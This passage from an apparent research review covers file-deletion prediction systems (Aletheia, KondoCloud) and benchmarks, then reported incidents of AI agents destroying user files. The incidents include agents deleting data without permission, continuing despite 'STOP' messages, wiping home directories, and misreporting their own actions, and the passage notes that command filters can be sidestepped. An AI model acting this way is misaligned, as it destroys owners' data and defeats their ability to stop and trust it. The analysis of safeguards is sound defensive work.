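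These areas average over the whole ranking. A program that deletes files by itself would delete only those at the top of the list, where even a few mistakes could outweigh the benefit of its correct deletions.

### What the mistakes would cost

For the final decision, Khan and colleagues break down the errors by what the owner wanted:

| Owner's decision | Predicted keep | Predicted delete | Predicted protect |
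|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Delete | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Protect | 56% | 7% | 37% |

Most errors are harmless to the owner's collection, since leaving an unwanted file in place only costs space or a little privacy. To see how often Aletheia would delete something the owner wants, imagine an account of 1,000 files with the same mix of decisions as the study: 520 to keep, 400 to delete and 80 to protect. Aletheia would flag 300 of the unwanted files for deletion, a recall of 75%. It would also flag about 52 files that the owner wanted to keep or protect:

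precision = 300 ÷ (300 + 52) ≈ 85%

At 79% accuracy, about one in every seven deleted files would be one its owner wanted to keep. The figures don't show how much those 52 files would matter to their owners.

A typical account might also have a different mix of files. The researchers were looking mainly for sensitive files, which are rare, so they deliberately included files likely to be sensitive. In the first round, they included files with words such as "passport" or "tax" in the name. In the second, they showed each person the 25 documents and 25 images that an early version of the classifier had ranked as most sensitive. This probably distorted the results for sensitivity more than those for retention value, since owners considered between 51% and 67% of the files worth keeping under each selection method.

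The participants in the Aletheia study weren't typical. All 108 were American, and 75 were under 35. They also had to let researchers scan their files, which may have put off people with especially private accounts.

### The same owners eight months later

Khan and colleagues also checked whether people stood by their decisions. About eight months after the second round, they invited the 23 participants who had wanted to delete or protect at least 10 of their 50 files, and 16 took part. Each person saw 10 of those files, chosen at random, along with their earlier decision about each, then decided again and explained why.

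Owners had originally wanted to delete 136 of the 160 files. They still wanted to delete 86% of these (about 117 files), but now wanted to keep 13% and protect 1% (about 19 files in total). Owners gave a sentimental reason for 37% of the changed decisions (about seven files). One person said that seeing a photo again "brings back good memories". For the other 63% (about twelve files), owners had realized that they might need the file after all.

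People changed their minds more often about the 24 files they had wanted to protect. They still wanted to protect 48% of them, but now wanted to delete the 42% that were no longer useful. Khan and colleagues point out that an owner can protect a file now and delete it later, but cannot protect a file that is already deleted.

Only one participant had deleted the files in the meantime. The others hadn't lost anything by saying "delete", because the study left their accounts unchanged. People might choose more carefully if their answer took effect immediately, and less carefully if they had 1,000 files to get through.

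The 86% is also only a rough guide to how stable such decisions are. Showing people their earlier answers probably encouraged them to answer the same way again. The researchers invited only people who had wanted to delete or protect a fair number of files, and with 16 participants, one or two indecisive people could have accounted for many of the changes. The follow-up left out files that people had wanted to keep as they were, though they might since have stopped wanting some of them.

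Even so, the follow-up shows a problem with treating one stated choice as the truth. Aletheia learns to predict what an owner said on one day. If it predicted those answers perfectly and deleted files accordingly, about one in seven of the deleted files would be something the owner wanted eight months later. Its actual mistakes come on top of that. If owners changed their minds equally often about the files it correctly flagged, the share of its deletions that they had wanted and still wanted would be:

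0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 0.73

This estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic, because the files that are easiest to flag, such as one a participant called "total junk", may also be the ones people are least likely to reconsider. The estimate still shows why accuracy on a single set of answers is a poor measure of how safe deletion would be.

If a program had deleted the seven sentimental files after the first survey, their owners might never have noticed, since it was seeing the photos again that made the owners want to keep them. Petrelli and Whittaker's participants similarly came to value their digital mementos more after thinking about them. A developer who counted only complaints or attempts to recover files would mistakenly conclude that these deletions had been correct.

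One remedy is to give a decision to delete less weight than a decision to keep. A program could leave a file alone if its owner says "keep", but hide it and ask again later if the owner says "delete". The waiting period would have to be long, because a trash folder that empties after a month would not have helped someone who changed their mind in the eighth month.

### What a newer model could add

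Aletheia's methods date from 2021. Averaging the embeddings of a document's words loses their order, so a draft contract and the signed version may look almost identical. A modern LLM could read both and work out that the draft is probably expendable. It could also recognize that a scan shows a child's drawing, whereas 2021 software might have produced only a label such as "art". It would still have to guess whether the owner cares about that drawing, unless other files or messages contained a clue.

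Nobody seems to have published a test of how well LLMs predict which of their own files people would keep or delete. Repeating the original test with an LLM would take new volunteers, because the LLM would need the files themselves, and Khan and colleagues stored only labels, counts and other extracted features to protect their participants' privacy.

The closest later work, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025), compares how people and LLMs rate the privacy of texts, on a scale from "harmless" to "extremely private". These ratings depend only on what a text contains, while in Aletheia's study the owner's circumstances often mattered too. One participant wasn't worried about an old cover letter because the address and phone number in it were out of date, and another considered an ex-partner's resume sensitive for the ex but not for themselves. Agreement between people and LLMs about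 how private a text looks also wouldn't show whether its owner wants to keep it.

### Leaving the last word to the owner

Khan and colleagues think that software should ask the owner to confirm before deleting files based on these predictions. They designed Aletheia to rank files for a person to review, and the slides for their conference talk link to a prototype web app called Cloudsweeper. In the example of 1,000 files, Aletheia would present about 352 for review. The owner could keep the 52 that it had wrongly flagged if they recognized those files and were still paying attention.

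Asking owners to confirm deletions protects their files only if the software waits for their approval. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an email agent deleted messages without approval in 30 of 100 test runs after a summary replaced its earlier conversation.

Owners may not want to review their files either. Englefield and Beale (2025), in *Deletion Considered Harmful*, surveyed 51 people about how they manage their files. On a scale from 0 (keeping everything) to 1 (always deleting things that have no further value), the median answer was 0.25. The median for sorting files into named categories, on a similar scale, was 0.875. Even the best-organized people rarely deleted anything. This is compatible with Kanich's finding that people are willing to delete, because they may readily agree to delete a file that a researcher shows them but seldom look for files to delete.

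People who deleted more also reported slightly more trouble finding what they needed (the correlation with success at finding files in current use was −0.215). Englefield and Beale conclude that deletion is harmful, but the correlation is too weak to show that. People who already struggle to find things may delete more to try to fix this.

Englefield and Beale argue more convincingly that deciding whether a file is expendable takes effort and a mistake can be permanent, while storing the file costs little. They say people are usually unwilling to leave deletion to an algorithm, but give no figures. They recommend archiving files or hiding them in a way the owner can reverse. That would suit most of what Aletheia flags, but not an old tax return with a Social Security number, which a thief could still find in an archive.

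Reversible deletion makes mistakes less serious but doesn't reduce the number of decisions. Aletheia evaluates each file separately, so an owner with 200 near-identical screenshots might have to confirm every one. KondoCloud, another 2021 system, instead uses the similarity between files to suggest other files the owner might want to move or delete.

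## KondoCloud: extending an owner's actions to similar files

KondoCloud makes suggestions only after the owner moves or deletes a file. If the owner moves a vacation photo to a new folder, it suggests moving similar photos there, and if the owner deletes an old handout, it suggests deleting similar handouts. Brackenbury, McNutt and colleagues (2021) built KondoCloud on the idea that people want to treat similar files alike. It generalizes from one action at a time by comparing files in pairs, whereas TidyBot's LLM summarizes several choices as a rule. The owner accepts or rejects each suggestion, so the program never deletes anything by itself.

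### Ten measures of similarity

KondoCloud compares pairs of files using ten features. Six apply to every pair, two only to pairs of text files and two only to pairs of images. It uses one model for text pairs, another for image pairs and a third for all other pairs.

| Feature | What it compares | Weight for two text files | Weight for two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last modified | How close in time the files last changed | 1.320 | 2.108 |
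| Filename | Overlap in two-letter chunks of the names | 0.873 | 0.557 |
| File size | How close the sizes are | 0.955 | 0.806 |
| Tree distance | Number of steps between the files through the folders | 1.031 | 1.777 |
| Shared users | Overlap in the people who have access | 0.579 | 0.520 |
| File contents | Overlap in chunks of the raw data | 0.102 | about 0 |
| Text contents | Cosine similarity of word embeddings | 0.319 | – |
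| Text topic | Cosine similarity of distinctive keywords | 0.131 | – |
| Image contents | Overlap in the objects that software detects | – | 1.008 |
| Image color | How close the average colors are | – | 1.044 |

The overlaps are Jaccard similarities, the number of distinct items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The names "thesis_v1" and "thesis_v2" share seven of their nine distinct two-character chunks, so their similarity is 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78.

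Logistic regression turns the features into a probability that the owner would want to manage the two files in the same way:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

z = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

If every feature runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), a perfect match on the last-modified feature makes the odds for two text files about 3.7 times as high as they would be with no match (e^1.320). A perfect match in keywords raises the odds by only 14% (e^0.131 ≈ 1.14). KondoCloud therefore relies mainly on when a document last changed and where the owner keeps it, and very little on its text.

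The weights come from 777 pairs of files whose owners had rated how far they agreed that "these files should be managed in similar ways". The researchers trained the models on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. They report the F1 score, the version of the F-score that gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

All three models scored at least 0.72. A model with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.65 would score 0.72. Reversing the two figures would give the same score but many more wrong suggestions. The scores are also rough, because only about 155 pairs were left to test the three models. The researchers had chosen many pairs that were likely to belong together, so precision would probably be lower across a whole account.

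### Separate thresholds for moving and deleting

KondoCloud makes a suggestion only if the probability is above a threshold. It keeps one threshold for moves and another for deletions, and both start at 0.65. Accepting a suggestion lowers the threshold for that type of action, and rejecting one raises it. The size of the nth change is:

step = 0.025^(1.025ⁿ)

Suppose an owner rejects the first suggested deletion. The step is 0.025^1.025, or about 0.023, so the deletion threshold rises to 0.673. KondoCloud would no longer suggest deleting a file with a probability of 0.66, but it would still suggest moving a file with that probability, because the threshold for moves is still 0.65. If the owner accepts the next deletion, the step is about 0.021 and the deletion threshold falls to 0.652.

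The steps shrink quickly, to about 0.002 by the twentieth, and add up to about 0.21. The threshold therefore always stays between about 0.44 and 0.86, so an owner who rejects every suggested deletion will still get some. Ten accepted deletions in a row bring the threshold to just under 0.50. KondoCloud then suggests deleting files even when it estimates only about a 50% chance that deletion is right. An owner could easily accept ten deletions while clearing out screenshots, and the lower threshold would still apply when they moved on to family photos.

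Suggestions expire after the owner takes ten more actions, or five of a different type, and Brackenbury and colleagues treat an expired suggestion as a rejection. This assumption is safer for deletions, but it is often wrong about what people want. Participants in the later test considered 170 of 306 unaccepted suggestions sensible. They either hadn't seen 124 of those 170 or weren't sure whether they had.

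### How people tidy without suggestions

Before building KondoCloud, the researchers watched 69 people spend 30 minutes organizing simulated copies of their own Google Drive accounts. The median account held 417 files. Participants took 5,005 actions, of which 66.2% were moves, 16.6% deletions, 13.1% folder creations and 4.1% renames.

Their styles differed greatly, with one person taking 12 actions and another taking 240. Forty people mainly moved files into new folders, nine mainly moved them into existing folders, and nine mainly deleted them. Two people only deleted files, and one only moved them. This variety is why the thresholds are separate, since a suggestion to delete is of little use to someone who only wants to sort.

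The share of actions that were deletions understates how much people deleted, because deleting several selected files at once counts as one action. The 104 bulk deletions removed an average of 9.1 files or folders each, about 946 in total, compared with 728 that people deleted one at a time. So people deleted more than half of these files and folders in groups they had selected themselves. KondoCloud could suggest adding similar files that the owner can't see in the same folder.

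### What people accepted

The researchers then tested KondoCloud with new participants. The paper reports that 36 of them saw suggestions and 23 didn't. It gives the total as 62 in its abstract and 59 elsewhere. The lower number is probably correct because it matches the group sizes and the charts of participants' answers.

Of the 36 people who saw suggestions, 17 accepted at least a tenth of them, 8 accepted fewer and 11 accepted none. Six people accounted for 60% of all the accepted suggestions, so the overall rates don't describe a typical user:

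| | Moves | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,561 | 295 |
| Accepted | 348 (22%) | 125 (42%) |
| Carried out by hand instead | 146 (9%) | 53 (18%) |
| Carried out either way | 494 (32%) | 178 (60%) |
| Carried out by people who saw no suggestions | 32% | 37% |

For the last row, the researchers worked out what KondoCloud would have suggested to the other group and checked how often those people took those actions without being prompted.

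People accepted suggested deletions almost twice as often as suggested moves. KondoCloud's suggestions didn't account for where a move would put a file. In the earlier study, 97.5% of the files people moved directly ended up deeper in the folders, but 44% of KondoCloud's suggested moves would have brought a file closer to the top level. People accepted only 2 of those 683 suggestions. They accepted 39% of the other moves, which is close to the rate for deletions, so the overall difference doesn't show that similarity is a better guide to what people want to delete than to what they want to move.

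Seeing KondoCloud's suggestions does not seem to have affected how many of the suggested moves people made, but it may have led them to make more of the suggested deletions (60%, against 37% in the group that saw no suggestions). The comparison is shaky, because the 37% is based on only 123 deletions that KondoCloud would have suggested. KondoCloud also lowers its threshold for making suggestions when people accept them, so people who like to delete receive more suggestions, which raises the 60% figure. If the effect is real, KondoCloud may have found junk that owners had overlooked, or persuaded them to delete files they would otherwise have kept.

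Some evidence suggests that KondoCloud found files owners had overlooked. In 26% of the accepted deletions, the file was in a different folder from the file the owner had just deleted, compared with only 4% of the suggested deletions that people made by hand.

The researchers also asked about 61 accepted suggestions. People said they would have done the same anyway in 50 cases and that the suggestion surprised them in 11 (18%, although the paper's introduction gives 15%). One person wrote, "How did your system know it was a useless file?" Another accepted a suggestion despite seeing no connection between the two files, which looks more like misplaced trust than a useful discovery. Nobody checked later whether people still agreed with the deletions, although Khan and colleagues did so for Aletheia.

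None of these actions changed the participants' real accounts, and the researchers told them so. Accepting a bad deletion had no consequences for them, and they had to keep organizing for half an hour. Brackenbury and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to take more or fewer actions of certain types. The 42% figure is therefore probably too high for deletions with real consequences, though some people may also have ignored good suggestions because they had nothing to gain.

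Even under these conditions, a program that made all 295 suggested deletions without asking would have removed 117 files that their owners left in place.

### Drafts and final versions

The idea behind KondoCloud came from an earlier survey. Brackenbury, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Files of a Feather Flock Together?*, showed 50 people 18 pairs of files each from their own cloud accounts. Participants rated whether the files in each pair were similar in four ways:

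- **Topic:** they concern the same subject, such as a photo of a dog and a document about dog grooming.
- **Purpose:** they serve the same task, such as two documents for a tax return.
- **Creation context:** they come from the same time, place or person.
- **Derivation:** they are versions of the same item, or one led to the other, such as an outline and the finished paper.

Participants also rated whether they would want to find, move or delete the two files together. They wanted to treat most similar pairs alike. For example, they wanted to move the two files together in 75% of pairs with a similar creation context, compared with 18% of other pairs. Asking about similarity first may have strengthened the link between similarity and wanting the same action, by prompting people to give consistent answers.

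People wanted to move the two files together in 27% of randomly chosen pairs, but to delete them together in only 16%. Most of the features that predicted their answers also had weaker effects for deletion. A complete match in filenames multiplied the odds of a more favorable rating by 13.7 for moving and by 4.3 for deleting. A complete match in the objects shown in two images multiplied those odds by 10.1 for moving, but had no statistically significant effect for deleting. KondoCloud still uses the same probability for both actions, because it was trained only on whether the owner would manage the files "in similar ways".

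For a program that deletes files, similarity is most dangerous when one file is derived from another. Suppose an owner finishes a thesis and deletes the draft, "thesis_v1", because the final version, "thesis_v2", exists. KondoCloud's first suggestion could easily be to delete "thesis_v2" too, because it has almost the same name and text, is in the same folder and has the same readers.

More accurate measures of similarity would not prevent this mistake, since the two files really are similar. KondoCloud's features are also symmetric. They include the time between the two files' last changes, but not which file is newer, so the pair gets the same probability whether the owner has just deleted the draft or the final version.

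The same problem arises with photos. A parent with twenty near-identical pictures of a birthday cake may delete nineteen and keep the best one. The last picture's retention value rises as the others are deleted, because it becomes the only record of the cake. But each deletion the parent accepts lowers KondoCloud's threshold, making the program more likely to suggest deleting the last picture too. A simple safeguard would be never to suggest deleting the last file in a group of near-copies. The owner would then still have one picture, though not necessarily the best.

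### Rules the owner can check

KondoCloud presents suggestions one by one, even when a single action produces many (230 in one case). People usually accepted either most or none of a large set, and 58% of those who saw suggestions wanted them in groups.

Brackenbury, Chard and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing Sets of Related ML-Driven Recommendations for Improving File Management*, developed a way to describe a group with a short rule. In one example, the rule covers files in a "diversity committee" folder that somebody last modified between 9:08 and 12:33 on a particular day. The program builds a rule step by step:

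1. It starts with the files that KondoCloud's classifier would suggest.
2. It tries conditions on names, dates, folders, sizes and other attributes.
3. It adds the condition that brings the files covered by the rule closest to the original suggestions.
4. It repeats this until no further condition improves the match.
5. It changes the group to contain exactly the files that fit the rule.

The last step makes the description accurate, but it can add files that the classifier never suggested and remove some that it did. The rules matched the original suggestions with an average score of 68.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. The researchers argue that the change might improve a group by smoothing out the classifier's errors. Their argument has some support, because participants considered the files in the altered groups about as closely related as those in the other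 groups.

In the test, 44 people judged 563 scenarios based on their own files. In each one, they imagined that they had shared, moved or deleted one file, then saw a suggestion to do the same to a group of files. Every suggestion came with a list of the files, and some also had a written rule or a diagram. With a written rule, people said they could pick out the files the explanation covered in 68% of scenarios, and that they would feel more confident acting without examining every file in 46%. With only the list, the figures were 50% and 36%.

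These opinions do not show that people could apply the rules. The researchers did not ask anyone to identify the files a rule covered, or test whether people would notice an important file hidden in a group. Greater confidence could even be harmful. The rule "The filenames start with 'thesis'" is easy to understand and sounds safe to an owner who is thinking about drafts, but it also covers the final version. Someone reading a list of seven files, the median group size, would probably notice the final version. Few people would read the list for the largest group, which had 1,179 files, so people may check only the rule.

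### Does deleting files help people find the rest?

KondoCloud's designers assume that unneeded files make the others harder to find. Englefield and Beale tested this assumption in a survey reported in *Deletion Considered Harmful*. Participants, who included professionals, students, musicians and retired people, used nine-point scales to rate how they managed various types of material. They also rated how easily they could find things they needed for a current activity or wanted to reuse from an earlier project, and how satisfied they were with this ability.

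The weak link between deletion and trouble finding files in current use also appeared in the other three measures, with correlations between −0.141 and −0.181. Englefield and Beale also divided the answers into those from people who deleted little and those from people who deleted a lot. These are the shares of favorable answers within each group:

| | Delete little | Delete a lot |
|---|---|---|
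| Can easily find things for a current activity | 88% | 78% |
| Satisfied with finding them | 83% | 78% |
| Can easily find things to reuse | 66% | 55% |
| Satisfied with finding them | 69% | 55% |

Most people who deleted a lot could still find what they needed. Englefield and Beale write that heavier deletion helps only "about 13-18%" of those who do it, but they appear to have divided that group's favorable answers by everyone's answers. Only about a quarter of all the answers came from that group.

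The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Englefield and Beale report a p-value of 0.013 for the correlation of −0.141, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur 1.3% of the time if there were no real link. With one answer from each of 51 people, the p-value would be about 0.3. A correlation of this size needs roughly 300 answers to reach 0.013, so Englefield and Beale seem to have counted several answers from each person as if they came from different people.

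Even a strong correlation would not show that deletion made retrieval worse. Poor retrieval could lead people to delete more, or other habits could affect both. In this study, people who deleted more also tended to file less (a correlation of −0.252), and Englefield and Beale report that filing is associated with better retrieval. Some of the apparent harm from deletion could therefore come from filing less.

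Englefield and Beale's own data would allow a fairer comparison. They sorted the answers into nine strategies. Two of these involve careful filing with well-developed categories but differ greatly in how much people delete (0.09 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1). If deletion itself makes things harder to find, people who use the high-deletion strategy should do worse, but Englefield and Beale don't report retrieval results for each strategy. Researchers could get even more convincing evidence by randomly assigning people to delete or archive their unneeded files, then asking them months later to find specific things.

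The effect may also depend on which files people delete. Englefield and Beale complain that Gmail can keep dozens of near-identical drafts of a message, which makes it hard to find the version the person sent. Deleting those drafts would almost certainly help, but a program couldn't use KondoCloud's features to identify which version to keep.

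## Software agents with access to a whole computer

Aletheia predicts keep-or-delete decisions from labels and counts, and KondoCloud waits for the owner to act first. An AI agent that runs on somebody's computer, by contrast, can read every file, which gives it much better evidence about the owner, and can delete all of them with one command. Two benchmarks from April 2026 measure how much such agents can infer from a person's files. Most evidence about the files agents destroy comes from owners' online accounts of their losses.

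### What an agent can infer from files

*FileGram* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can infer people's habits from records of what they do with their files. Such records are private, so the researchers simulated 20 users. Each user has a role, a language and one of three settings for each of six habits. For example, one user keeps everything in a single folder and another nests folders at least three levels deep. The habit most relevant to deletion is curation, which ranges from active cleanup to keeping everything.

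An LLM agent then acted as each user in 32 tasks, such as creating a document or organizing a folder. This produced 640 sessions and 20,028 recorded actions. The record also includes the full contents of each new file and the exact edits to old ones. In five of each user's sessions, the agent shifted one habit by one setting, because real people aren't perfectly consistent.

The systems under test see these records but not the settings. They answer about 4,600 questions, most of them multiple-choice. For some, the system must identify a user's setting on one habit. For others, it must match an anonymous session to one of four users, predict how a user will carry out one task from records of the other 31 tasks, or find a session that belongs to somebody else.

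The best existing systems answered 48% to 50% of the questions correctly, and systems that also process images scored 44.7%. The researchers' own system, FileGramOS, scored 59.6%. Random guessing would be right on between 23% and 33% of the text-based multiple-choice questions, judging by the number of options. FileGramOS counts actions and keeps the edits, whereas some other systems first condense each session into a written summary, which can lose details, as TidyBot's summaries sometimes did. All the systems answered with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so they would probably score higher with a current one.

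Liu and colleagues argue that what a person writes and edits carries a much stronger personal signature than templates or downloaded material. That seems right as a guide to the person's habits, and it also has some bearing on which files are worth keeping, since a person's own essay may exist nowhere else, while a downloaded manual is usually still online. But an agent that relied on this rule would undervalue a voice message from a parent who has since died, because the owner neither wrote nor edited it.

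For *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 100 people, selected some of them and merged their real files into the collections of three fictional owners: a student who creates online content, a legal executive and a senior financial analyst. Together, the collections contain over 2,000 files and 42.4 GB of data.

To answer each of the 581 questions, an agent can search one owner's whole collection. One type of question, "factual retention", involves finding facts in the files, not deciding which files to keep. The other type, profiling, requires the agent to infer the owner's preferences, routines and ways of working from several files. In one example, the owner asks for a good plan for the afternoon of October 27, 2025. The agent has to find existing commitments in calendars and messages, then fit the plan to the owner's habits. The best commercial model scored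 48.3% on profiling. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to misreading images, audio and other material, and to giving answers without the right evidence.

Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can tell which files an owner would miss. FileGram's curation setting determines how much a user deletes in general, much like the per-person term in the collaborative filtering formula, but not which files a heavy deleter would be sorry to lose. FileGram also includes screen recordings of real people, but they were acting out assigned profiles.

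HippoCamp would be hard to adapt because each owner is a mixture of several people, so no one person can say which files in the whole collection matter. It also excludes files the computer generated automatically, which are often the safest to delete. However, some of the people who contributed files also wrote questions about them, so researchers building a future version could ask those people which files they would mind losing.

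### Four reported losses

Agents often control a computer by typing commands into a terminal. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the trash. Willison (2025), writing on a software blog, quotes a case in which the coding agent Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` and deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The first three items look like ordinary project folders. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the home directory, which holds nearly all of a user's own files.

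In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. The agent deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were over 15,000 photos. The photos included pictures of the children and their drawings.

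Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had deleted "what it thought was a separate empty folder". According to the Ukrainian site dev.ua, Davidov said the agent had been trying to rename the folder. Both could be true if the script was moving photos to a renamed folder and treated the original as an empty leftover. Either way, the agent was wrong about which folder the command would delete, and it doesn't seem to have judged the photos worthless.

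The photos weren't in the trash, and iCloud had already copied the new folder structure. Davidov recovered them only after Apple support pointed out a feature that restores an earlier state.

All of this comes from Davidov's account, which includes a screenshot of the agent's explanation, and agents are unreliable sources on their own mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent's own account is not enough to settle a claim about what it did.

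The second loss happened after Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. Her request, which Willison reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". Yue said this had worked well in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier parts of a conversation to save space, and the summary left out the instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes tests in which an email agent lost its approval rule in the same way.

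The agent then began deleting emails. It kept going while Yue sent four messages in three minutes, the last "STOP OPENCLAW", and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that she lost her entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says she lost a large part of it.

Yue had tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agent also made a judgment about value. The screenshots show that it took age as a sign that email was expendable, writing itself the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it". Khan and colleagues found that ranking images by age alone worked about as badly as chance. A better estimate of what Yue wanted to keep might have saved some messages, but the agent had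 no permission to delete any.

In the third case, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a drive when it should have deleted only a folder. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive*, a short AI-generated summary, describes the user as a Greek photographer who wasn't a developer and couldn't recover the data. Landymore mentions what appears to be the same case, but calls the user a programmer and says the agent was meant to delete a file cache. In both accounts, a narrow request led to the loss of a whole drive, but neither establishes how the command went wrong. In a similar report that Zhong and colleagues studied, malformed quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

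The fourth loss is the best confirmed. In July 2026, the AI investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the main agent was working on a cleanup task, and a second agent it used for review got the path wrong.

OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. In a terminal, the variable `$HOME` holds the path to the home directory. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the usual cause is that the model tries to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then mistakenly deletes the real home directory (quoted in Willison, 2026). This could happen if the new value applied only to an earlier command and `$HOME` had reverted by the time the agent cleaned up.

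OpenAI therefore confirmed the pattern, though the details of Shumer's loss still come from Shumer. Sottiaux also said the deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access, without a sandbox (a restriction on which files a command can reach) or automatic review of risky actions. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, a category that includes deleting data, more often than GPT-5.5.

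### Errors of scope and errors of value

Three more reports from 2026 help test whether agents usually lose files because they misjudge the files' value. In August, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable 5 to write a script to clean up temporary folders. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the model delegated checking the script to a copy of itself, but Anthropic's software switched the job to an older model, Opus 4.8.

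According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), Opus 4.8 then tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, and the script correctly identified the home directory as one of them. When the model deleted its test files afterward, it reused a variable that still held the path to the home directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work. Teaching the model that a home directory is valuable would not have prevented this, because the test had just confirmed it.

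In the same month, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the agent mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced backup and deleted it. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, but it started deleting files across the whole C: drive. All three reports depend on the users' accounts.

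| Agent | What it should have deleted | What it deleted | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Temporary Office files | Family photos | Wrong folder |
| OpenClaw | Nothing without approval | Much or all of an inbox | Lost instruction, then a judgment that old email was expendable |
| Antigravity | One folder | A whole drive | Wrong path |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably a temporary folder | Most of a home directory | Wrong path |
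| Claude Opus 4.8 | Its own test files | A home directory | Reused variable |
| Claude Opus 5 | A misplaced backup | A user's profile folder | Wrong folder |
| Codex on Windows | Unneeded project files | Files across a drive | Wrong scope, cause unknown |

In six of these seven cases, the agent seems to have deleted files outside the place it was supposed to clean. A more accurate prediction of what the owner valued could have helped if the agent had used it for a final check of the files it was actually about to delete. Without that check, the agent would have applied the prediction to the wrong files. An agent that listed the contents of Davidov's "empty" folder would have found thousands of photos, and could have known to stop with little knowledge of the family.

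The larger collection of reports only partly supports this conclusion. Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes of all 290 reports, and a report can have several:

| Cause | Example | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Deleting files instead of archiving them | 76 |
| Wrong scope | Deleting a whole project instead of the agent's own files | 50 |
| Instruction ignored | Skipping a rule it had acknowledged | 38 |
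| Instruction lost in compaction | Forgetting a rule in a long session | 28 |
| Incorrect use of a tool | Deleting the home directory instead of a file named "~" | 27 |

Wrong scope accounts for only 17% of the reports. Adding every case of incorrect tool use brings the total to at most 77 reports, about the same as for wrong goals. Most reported failures are therefore not errors of scope in this narrow sense, and few look like mistaken judgments about what an owner would miss.

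These figures may also understate how common such judgments are. The classification has no category for them, so they may be counted among the wrong goals. Zhong and colleagues excluded reports in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action, which may have removed some cases where an owner asked for a cleanup and the agent chose badly. The reports also cover more than deletion. Among the 207 with actual or demonstrated harm, writing to files was the most common problem (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%).

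The way people discover losses probably biases public reports more. An owner notices an empty drive immediately and may post about it that day. If an agent deletes one forgotten photo from a folder of thousands, the owner may never find out. The cloud storage studies found that people forget many of their files and may only want to keep one when they see it again. Public reports are therefore good evidence that errors of scope cause catastrophic losses, but poor evidence of how often agents misjudge individual files.

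Limits on where an agent may act are easier to enforce than rules about what its owner values, because a program can check them. Hua and colleagues propose that a company deposit money behind specific promises about its agent and pay users if the agent breaks them. The scheme covers only rules that a program can verify, such as a ban on acting outside an allowed area. It would not cover a promise never to delete anything the owner would miss, because somebody would have to interpret what the owner wanted.

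Recent changes to Codex also focus on scope. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI promised to steer users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards. By August, Codex checked the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). This check should catch a command aimed at the home directory, but it would not protect a photo in a folder that the agent has permission to clean.

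Checks before deletion matter because owners have little time to intervene. Shumer and Guillemot both stopped their agents, but too late. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another incident, an alleged one, in which Claude Code deleted about 466 files per second.

### Staging changes and undoing them

Asking the owner to approve every command is a safeguard that works badly in practice. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, a setting known informally as "YOLO mode". In 31 reports, which may overlap with those 80, the approval request gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

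Filters that block dangerous commands have a similar weakness. If a filter blocks `rm`, an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose putting the safeguard in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, because every change has to pass through it. Their version, YoloFS, works in four steps:

1. It stages every change. If the agent edits a file, YoloFS gives it a copy to work on. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent but leaves the original on the disk.
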